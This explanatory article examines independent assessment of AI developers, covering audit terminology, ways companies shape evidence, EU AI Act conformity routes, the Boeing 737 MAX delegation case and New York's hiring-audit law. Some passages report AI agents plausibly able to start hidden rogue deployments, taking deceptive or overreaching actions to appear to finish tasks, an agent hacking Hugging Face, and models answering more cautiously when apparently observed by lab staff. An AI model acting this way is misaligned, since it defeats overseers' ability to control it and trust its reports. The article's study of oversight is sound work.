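# Independent assessment of AI developers: how a company is kept from controlling its own compliance evidence

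## What independent assessment means and who does it

Independent assessment of AI developers is the examination of an AI company's systems and working practices by people outside the company. It is meant to help customers, investors, insurers, governments and the public decide how far to believe the company's claims about safety or obeying the law. Other industries have long had similar checks, such as accountants examining the books of listed companies and laboratories testing electrical goods before shops sell them. In AI, the practice is young and mostly voluntary. It gained much political weight in autumn 2026, when several leading developers signed a White House accord and, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) recounts, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

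The developer holds nearly all the evidence needed to check its claims. Suppose a company announces that its newest model refuses to help build biological weapons, and that its staff watch for misbehaviour by the AI agents at work inside the company. An outsider can try the public product but not the versions that only employees use, and cannot read the logs of what the agents did, see the company's unpublished tests, or question the engineers who know where the weak spots are. The company can't simply publish everything because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, some of these details would help people who want to break the safeguards, and others take an expert to interpret. An independent assessor therefore has to examine the evidence inside the company on everyone else's behalf.

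METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, carried out an independent assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. Nobody could have reached METR's findings from the public products alone. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking.

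### The basic terms

The assessed company is the developer or deployer being examined. An assessor is any outside body that examines it, and the criteria are the written requirements the assessor judges it against.

Evaluation means measuring or describing something, as when a visitor to a restaurant kitchen takes the temperature of the fridge. Verification means confirming a particular claim, as when the visitor checks the ingredients of a dish that the menu says contains no nuts. Brundage and colleagues use the words the same way for AI. Measuring how well a model writes malware is evaluation, and confirming a developer's claim about how much computing it used in training is verification. Assessment covers either or both.

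An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment. A qualified examiner systematically reviews a company's records, activities and technology, then reaches a formal conclusion about whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets the criteria. In the kitchen, the auditor is the hygiene officer who checks everything against the food code and decides whether the place passes.

Certification means a body checks a company or product against a standard and issues a certificate. For example, an organic-food certifier checks a restaurant before it may display the organic label. Accreditation means a higher body confirms that the certifier is itself competent and impartial. Companies often say "accredited" when they mean "certified".

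Assessments also differ in who does the checking. In first-party assessment, or self-assessment, an organization checks itself, as when a restaurant's cook fills in the kitchen's temperature log. In second-party assessment, a customer does the checking, as when a hotel that buys meals from the restaurant sends its own inspector. The hotel has good reason to be strict, but it is protecting itself and has little reason to tell anyone else what it found. In third-party assessment, the examiner, such as a hygiene officer, neither belongs to the restaurant nor buys from it.

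A third-party evaluator is outside the company it assesses but may still depend on that company for income. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and practitioners in the field, calls for more than third-party status. It says frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.

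Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems, which merges two of the terms. METR had to correct the same confusion about its own work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explaining that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything. An audit needs criteria, and Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Much of what the press calls AI auditing is therefore evaluation, or verification of a handful of claims.

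### The chain of bodies

In a mature system, three kinds of body stand between a company's claim and the people who rely on it. A standards organisation writes the criteria, a certification body or auditor applies them to the company, and an accreditor or regulator checks the certification body or auditor. Most of the people who use the result will never see the underlying evidence.

One part of the AI industry already has the full chain. ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in 2023. Schellman, an American compliance auditor, checked Anthropic against it and issued a certificate in January 2025. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor, accredits Schellman for this work. The chain ends with a customer, such as a bank deciding whether to let its staff use Claude, Anthropic's model. The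 bank cannot inspect Anthropic, so it relies on the certificate, which it can trust because the accreditor checks Schellman.

But this certificate covers whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept its processes under review, so a developer can hold it whatever its latest model can do. The assessment system is less complete for the question that worries most people, which is whether a frontier model (general-purpose AI no more than about a year behind the best) or the company running it is dangerous. Assessors such as METR exist, but agreed criteria are mostly missing and oversight of the assessors is only now taking shape. Johnson reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations", the private bodies that would employ evaluators, and another creating a registry of evaluators.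 Brundage and colleagues want a national "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises the accountants of American listed companies.

A missing link matters because each body is only as reliable as the check on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. That seems right, because readers who see a certificate tend to stop asking questions, whether the certificate is weak or strong.

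### Where a company can shape the evidence

A company can get the result it wants without forging anything. It can influence an assessment at eight stages, and controlling any one of them may be enough.

1. Whether an assessment happens: a company that may decline or postpone will submit the systems it expects to pass.
2. The criteria: a company that writes its own requirements can set them at a level its systems already meet.
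3. The choice and pay of the assessor: a company that picks and pays its examiner can shop for a lenient one, and an examiner who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient.
4. The assessor's licence: where companies dominate the licensing body, or no such body exists, careless and compliant assessors stay in business.
5. Access and scope: a company that draws the boundary of the examination can leave the riskiest model, team or period outside it.
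6. The records: a company that keeps the only copy of its logs can select, edit or delete them before anyone else reads them.
7. The tests: a company that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer them, or can supply a version that differs from the one in use.
8. The report: a company that can edit, delay or block publication will let the good news out first, and perhaps nothing else.

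Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop held that year at which Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, described the normal practice in AI as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outsiders have since gained a larger role, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still found that assessors usually got access to unpublished information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that developers could substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

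Strength at one stage of an assessment does not make up for weakness at another. Until recently, outside evaluators typically tested the finished model shortly before release. They could be honest, skilled and free to publish, and still miss the main problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI agent hacked a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo, itself an evaluator, wants assessors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It is moving into such work and so has a commercial interest in recommending it, but that does not affect the point about timing.

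Much of the distortion requires no intent to deceive. Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams pressured to narrow a review's scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead, and close-knit groups whose members keep their doubts to themselves. People in these situations may believe everything they tell an assessor.

### Error and deception

An error is a false statement that the company would correct if it knew about it. Deception is a false or misleading impression that the company creates or preserves on purpose. Unlike errors, which don't change in response to an assessor's search, deception can be planned around it.

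If a company has 10,000 incident records and its staff have carelessly misclassified 100 of them, an assessor who draws 300 records at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. If the staff know about the 100 and remove them before handing over the file, the assessor won't find any of them, however large the sample. A second source that the company does not control, such as a customer's complaint or a log on somebody else's server, would help because the assessor could compare it with the file.

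METR relied on Anthropic's cooperation when it reviewed a risk report the company wrote in summer 2025. The unpublished evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. Comparing these sources can reveal honest mistakes, since a document may contradict an interview, but it is a poor way to detect concealment because all of them came from Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Anthropic concealed anything, but the method could not have ruled it out. Brundage and colleagues make this distinction in their proposed AI Assurance Levels, four grades of confidence in an audit. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

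Half-truths fall between the two. A company may answer each question accurately and never mention the experiment that would have prompted a different question.

In AI, unlike in financial auditing, the product as well as the company may deceive the assessor. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished them. A company could therefore pass on a false record in good faith. Test results may also depend on who appears to be running the test. Krywko describes work by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be employees of AI labs.

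### Who assesses frontier AI in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest government assessor about which there is clear public information. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100 in May. The institute lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, and a budget of £66 million a year. It tests leading models before release but has no regulatory power. The newspaper reported that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained, while the institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true, depending on what that phrase covers.

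Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked its staff to report there informally. Some observers hope that this will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. This risk exists even when an assessor is independent of the company, because it may still answer to someone else with a stake in the result.

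METR is the most prominent of the non-profits. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In October Anthropic began giving one of METR's teams employee-like access, and named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as another of its evaluators. The field is small and its people know one another. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies.

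Commercial firms are entering the field with far more money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) observes that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and certification firms like Schellman check management systems.

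Very small teams can do the deepest work. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises turned up new vulnerabilities. One or two people can test a monitoring system in three weeks, but they cannot audit a whole company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one goes unaudited.

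## Deciding when a company may assess itself

Lawmakers designing an assessment regime must first decide whether a company may judge its own compliance or must bring in an outsider. They tend to let companies assess most products themselves and require an outside check on a few. They then have to set the criteria for requiring an outside check and decide who applies those criteria to a particular system.

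### The arguments for each

Self-assessment is quick and cheap. The engineers who built a model already know how they trained it and which tests caused problems. An outsider first has to negotiate a contract, pass security checks and learn the system, and by then the company may have changed it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Unlike a team that visits once a year, the company's own staff can rerun a test after every change.

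Qualified outside assessors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reports that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that few people combine skill at testing AI with expertise in a field like biosecurity. A law requiring outside assessment of every AI product would either occupy these people with harmless products or leave some assessments to assessors who lack the necessary expertise.

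The Forum holds that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". Outsiders can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledges that a reviewer who reads documents learns how the developer meant a safeguard to work, but may not learn how it performs under attack. Exact replication can also require techniques the company keeps secret, and even with them, a model may answer the same prompt differently on the next run. Given these limits, an outside team could not take over a developer's daily safety work.

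This doesn't show that the company should make the final judgment on whether its model is safe. A biologist who helps a developer design its own tests may improve them, but doesn't give the public an independent check. The Forum also lets the developer decide the timing and depth of outside work, and accepts that sufficiently independent internal staff could do some of the open-ended testing it describes. A company could follow all of this without ever being assessed by an outsider it had not invited.

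The main argument against relying on internal teams is that pressure to launch can distort a review even when everyone is honest. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies assess themselves has a poor record in other industries. Many results in frontier testing are ambiguous, and someone whose colleagues are waiting to launch will be inclined to interpret them favorably. The Forum itself suggests that outsiders rerun tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold, where a favorable interpretation does the most damage.

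Both sides can be right, because doing the safety work and judging it are different jobs. The company has to do most of the work, but whether it may also judge it should depend on who would notice a mistake. If a transcription tool keeps getting words wrong, its customers can see that and buy another. A job applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects will probably never find out, and the victims of a model that helps someone make a pathogen are not its customers. Competition does little to correct failures like these, so the case for an outside assessor is much stronger.

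### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act applies most of its requirements to two kinds of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice. The second is AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that already has its own EU safety laws, such as a medical device, lift or toy. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, showing that the system meets the Act's requirements for things like data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

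The provider assesses itself for every listed use except biometrics. The Act provides no other procedure for these uses, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers may hire an outside assessor, but the law doesn't require one.

The Act calls this procedure internal control. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI, complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the system after sale match that documentation. In each check, the company reviews its own work and documents. If its staff forgot to test a hiring model on applicants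 over 60, they may well overlook the gap again in the review.

The justification is mostly about capacity. According to the European Commission's *Recital 125*, which explains the lawmakers' reasoning, Europe's professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, and the listed uses carry different risks. The recital therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission may later extend it to the other listed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough assessors exist. It will have trouble judging how well internal control works, since most of the evidence will come from the companies that use it.

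Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, may need assessment by a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated. The route depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A biometric provider that has applied such standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if the standards don't exist and the Commission has issued no "common specifications" in their place, or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public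 authority takes the notified body's place.

The reasoning seems to be that a detailed standard leaves the company less to interpret, so it needs less supervision. That is reasonable, but the company still decides whether it has applied the standard in full, and if it gets this wrong, it will also have chosen the wrong assessment route.

The notified body's examination goes well beyond internal control. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where its task requires this. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It may inspect the trained model, including the parameters, only after exhausting all other reasonable means. If it finds fault with the training data, the provider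 must retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits, may visit the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and reviews any change that could affect compliance.

AI in regulated products is assessed under the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Here too, following standards can remove the need for an outside assessor. European toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess a toy itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. A maker of a toy with a high-risk AI component keeps that option, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July, states that adding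 AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
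| Biometrics, without them | A notified body, or a public authority for police and immigration systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus also made the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, responsible for any third-party assessment required when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, although the provider pays its costs directly. The assessor therefore has a public client, and the Commission can withdraw the job at once if the assessor does it badly. But the rule will seldom affect frontier developers, because it mostly excludes AI in regulated products, and biometrics is the only listed use that requires a notified body.

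### The dates now in force

No provider has to complete any of these procedures yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027, but the omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said it did so because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that supervise the system. Notified bodies that already work under product-safety laws may assess AI in products covered by those laws if they have passed certain checks, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

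Each month of delay lets more systems onto the market that may never be assessed, by the provider or anyone else. A high-risk system is exempt from the rules if its provider lawfully sold or deployed at least one unit of the same type and model before the relevant date, and it stays exempt until the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

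CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of the standards in July, covering AI providers' quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. EN 18286 alone won't let a biometric provider assess itself instead of using a notified body. That option depends on standards for the system itself, covering matters like data and accuracy, whereas EN 18286 covers how the company organises its work.

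### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fall under a separate part of the AI Act, which involves no conformity assessment or notified bodies. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is optional, and developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign in 2025. The underlying legal duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, access to models or a recall.

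The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers only models with "systemic risk", which means the most capable ones. Its signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to the company's own testing. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

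The Code has two exemptions from outside evaluation. Under the first, a developer may skip it for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the Code's process or was on the market before the Code. The developer has to know the reference model well. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and must not differ in any known way that could raise the risk. This is sensible for minor updates, since repeating a full evaluation would waste scarce assessors' time. However, the developer picks the reference model, runs the benchmarks and decides whether the differences matter. If the benchmarks don't cover a new ability, the comparison will miss it, and the model won't get the outside evaluation that might have found it.

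The other exemption is for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator but can't appoint one. It must start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it has identified. If it still finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Without this exemption, a release could be blocked because every evaluator was busy. But the company largely decides who counts as qualified, and it sets the terms for evaluators. It could create an apparent shortage by offering a short deadline and a restrictive contract. Claims that no evaluator was available should become less convincing as more evaluators enter the field, provided the AI Office asks to see whom the company approached and what it offered them.

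Even when a developer appoints an outside evaluator, the evaluation may not be thorough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, and that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

### Boeing and delegated certification

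Some regulators keep the formal decision but authorise the company's own employees to do much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked this way for decades because it has far too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people acted for the FAA, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. Members of the unit had a duty to represent the regulator's interests, but Boeing chose, managed and paid them.

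Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS relied on a single sensor that gave a false reading, and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Before the crashes, the FAA had delegated most of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

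An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had known about the danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test and did not report it to the agency. According to minutes from 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees representing the FAA agreed to this.

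The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who answered perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it, partly because the information was scattered across many documents.

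The case counts against the argument that insiders make better assessors because they know more. The people with the relevant knowledge had an explicit duty to the regulator, and they still did not pass the information on. Delegation can work, since American aviation became remarkably safe while relying on it. The mistake here was to leave the assessment of a new, safety-critical function largely to the company's staff when the regulator did not understand the function well enough to question their conclusions. AI developers often introduce functions like this.

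Congress kept delegation but limited it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it at large aircraft manufacturers, and to assign its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA can't delegate its findings on certain critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave, which it never properly did for MCAS.

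In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Congress could give these employees a direct line to the regulator, but Boeing still employed them, and the panel found that some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

### New York's hiring law

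On paper, New York City's Local Law 144 is stricter than the EU's rules, which let the makers of similar tools assess themselves. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

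But each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters look briefly at the tool's score before deciding can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it reached this conclusion.

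Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the effect in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators search employers' websites and job postings for the audit reports and notices, as applicants would. Of the 391 employers checked, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice.

The study could not determine how many employers were breaking the law. A missing report might mean that the employer used no such tool, used one but considered it exempt, or was ignoring its duties. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer is obeying the law. Journalists, applicants and researchers can't hold an employer to account for a missing audit if they don't know whether it was required to have one.

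Self-selection may also have made the published results look better. Bias audits report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps the tools were fair, but an employer with a worse result could also have decided that the law didn't apply to it and left the audit unpublished.

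A regulator with access to employers could have cleared this up. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints. It had received two in about two years. One would expect complaints to be rare, because a rejected applicant has little way of knowing that a tool was involved. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

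The 17 cases are only potential violations, but the gap shows that weak enforcement was part of the problem, as well as the wording of the law. Better inspectors would still have faced a basic difficulty, because the city had no list of the employers that had exempted themselves.

The EU also lets companies exempt themselves. A provider may conclude that a system with a listed use doesn't count as high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still write down its reasoning before putting the system on the market, give this to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The omnibus kept the registration but dropped the short public summary of the provider's reasons. Outsiders will therefore be able to see in the database that a company has exempted its hiring software, but not why. Regulators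 can use the database to choose which explanations to read.

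## Setting the criteria the company is judged by

A company can shape the result of an outside assessment by writing the criteria. Suppose the company promises in its safety policy to test every "major" model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but the policy lets the company decide which models are major. In one year it releases ten models, calls three major and tests those three. An honest auditor reads the policy, inspects the records of all three tests and correctly concludes that the company kept its promise, even though it released the other seven models untested.

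Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and to choose their own measurements where the company's are poor. That only helps if better criteria exist, and these could come from four sources.

| Source of criteria | Who drafts them | Who approves them | How specific they are | How a company can weaken them |
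|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety framework | Company staff | The company's leaders | Some firm thresholds, many words like "appropriate" | Revise the framework before a difficult launch |
| Consensus standard | Experts appointed through national standards bodies | The national standards bodies | Detailed on process, rarely on results | Send many experts and offer its own policy as the first draft |
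| Insurer's standard, such as AIUC-1 | The insurance business | The insurance business | About 50 requirements for AI agents | Press an owner that needs customers |
| Government requirement | Officials and legislators | A legislature or agency | Anything from "appropriate" to a fixed number | Lobby for loose wording, or supply the assumptions behind the numbers |

### Developers' own frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework. It typically lists dangerous abilities, sets thresholds at which a model counts as having one, and describes the safeguards that the company will then apply. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework of this kind fits the company's systems better than any general standard could, and the company can update it as soon as it learns something new.

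The company can also change its criteria when they become inconvenient. In the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is defensible, since a safeguard that only one company applies may do little for the world's safety. But it means that an auditor who checks OpenAI against its framework is using criteria that OpenAI may change in response to a competitor's release.

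Making these promises legally binding gives companies a reason to word them vaguely, and the more a regulator punishes broken promises, the stronger that reason becomes. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. A developer that promises to test "within 14 days" can break the law by testing a day late, but it would rarely break the law if it had promised only to test "in a timely manner".

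One remedy is for the authorities to prescribe what a framework must contain, as the EU's Code of Practice does for developers that sign it. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one commitment requires developers to define and allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), describe the allocation in their frameworks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An assessor can ask for the names and budgets. The same commitment also requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", but it would be much harder for an assessor to fail a company on that.

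### How a consensus standard is made

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and the IEC's joint committee on information technology. Its members are national standards bodies, such as America's ANSI and Germany's DIN. They nominate experts, who draft the text in working groups and try to reach consensus. ISO considers consensus reached when no important group still opposes the text on a point of substance, even if not everyone agrees.

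The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft, with one vote per country. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. This process usually takes years, and it favours wording that people who disagree can all accept.

The European committee, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are also national bodies. It was set up in 2021, and in 2023 the Commission asked it to write the standards for the AI Act. Experts join through their national body, but in the working groups they speak for themselves and their employers. The national bodies take a position only later, when a finished draft goes to a 12-week public enquiry. Anyone may send comments through a national body during the enquiry, and the national bodies vote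 on the draft. A second, formal vote normally follows, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. The Commission then reviews the text and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

JTC 21 can also adopt standards from SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, objects that small companies, academics and civil society have even less say at the international level.

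### The charge of capture

The best-known count of who writes the European standards is in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The group searched LinkedIn and public documents and identified 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee.

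The European Commission has given two different accounts of the membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it said there were more than 200 members, accepted that industry was the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical work. In February 2026, it instead pointed the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

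Both counts may be wrong. The first misses anyone who doesn't advertise their committee work, and the second depends on who answered and on whether a consultant with corporate clients is classed as independent. Outsiders can't check them, because the committee's list shows which national body sent each expert but not who employs them.

A headcount may not be the best measure of influence. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for a European consumer organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company with branches in several countries can join the national body in each. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that drafting often starts with an empty page, so those who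 already have an internal policy can frame the draft. These witnesses are mostly critics, but the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, also said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, and that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements.

Defenders of the system reply that the work needs engineers who build AI, most of whom work for companies. The Commission argues that no AI provider could take part if JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to hide which experts they employ. The Commission also argues that publishing working papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, which seems a weak reason to withhold documents that may acquire the force of law.

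They also point to the national votes and the public enquiry. The votes are a real check, though a weaker one if the same company is advising several of the countries. The enquiry has let outsiders point out loopholes before the text is final. But according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the organisations decided to skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry result was positive, and to leave any comments for the next version. A delayed standard may therefore be published with a loophole that someone has already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

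The Commission's review looks like the strongest safeguard. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Member states and the European Parliament can object even after a standard is cited. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open.

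### The AI Act standards in late 2026

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed the process and acquired legal effect. The risk management draft was still in public enquiry in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry in May, and iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a standards seller's catalogue page, lists publication for January 2027.

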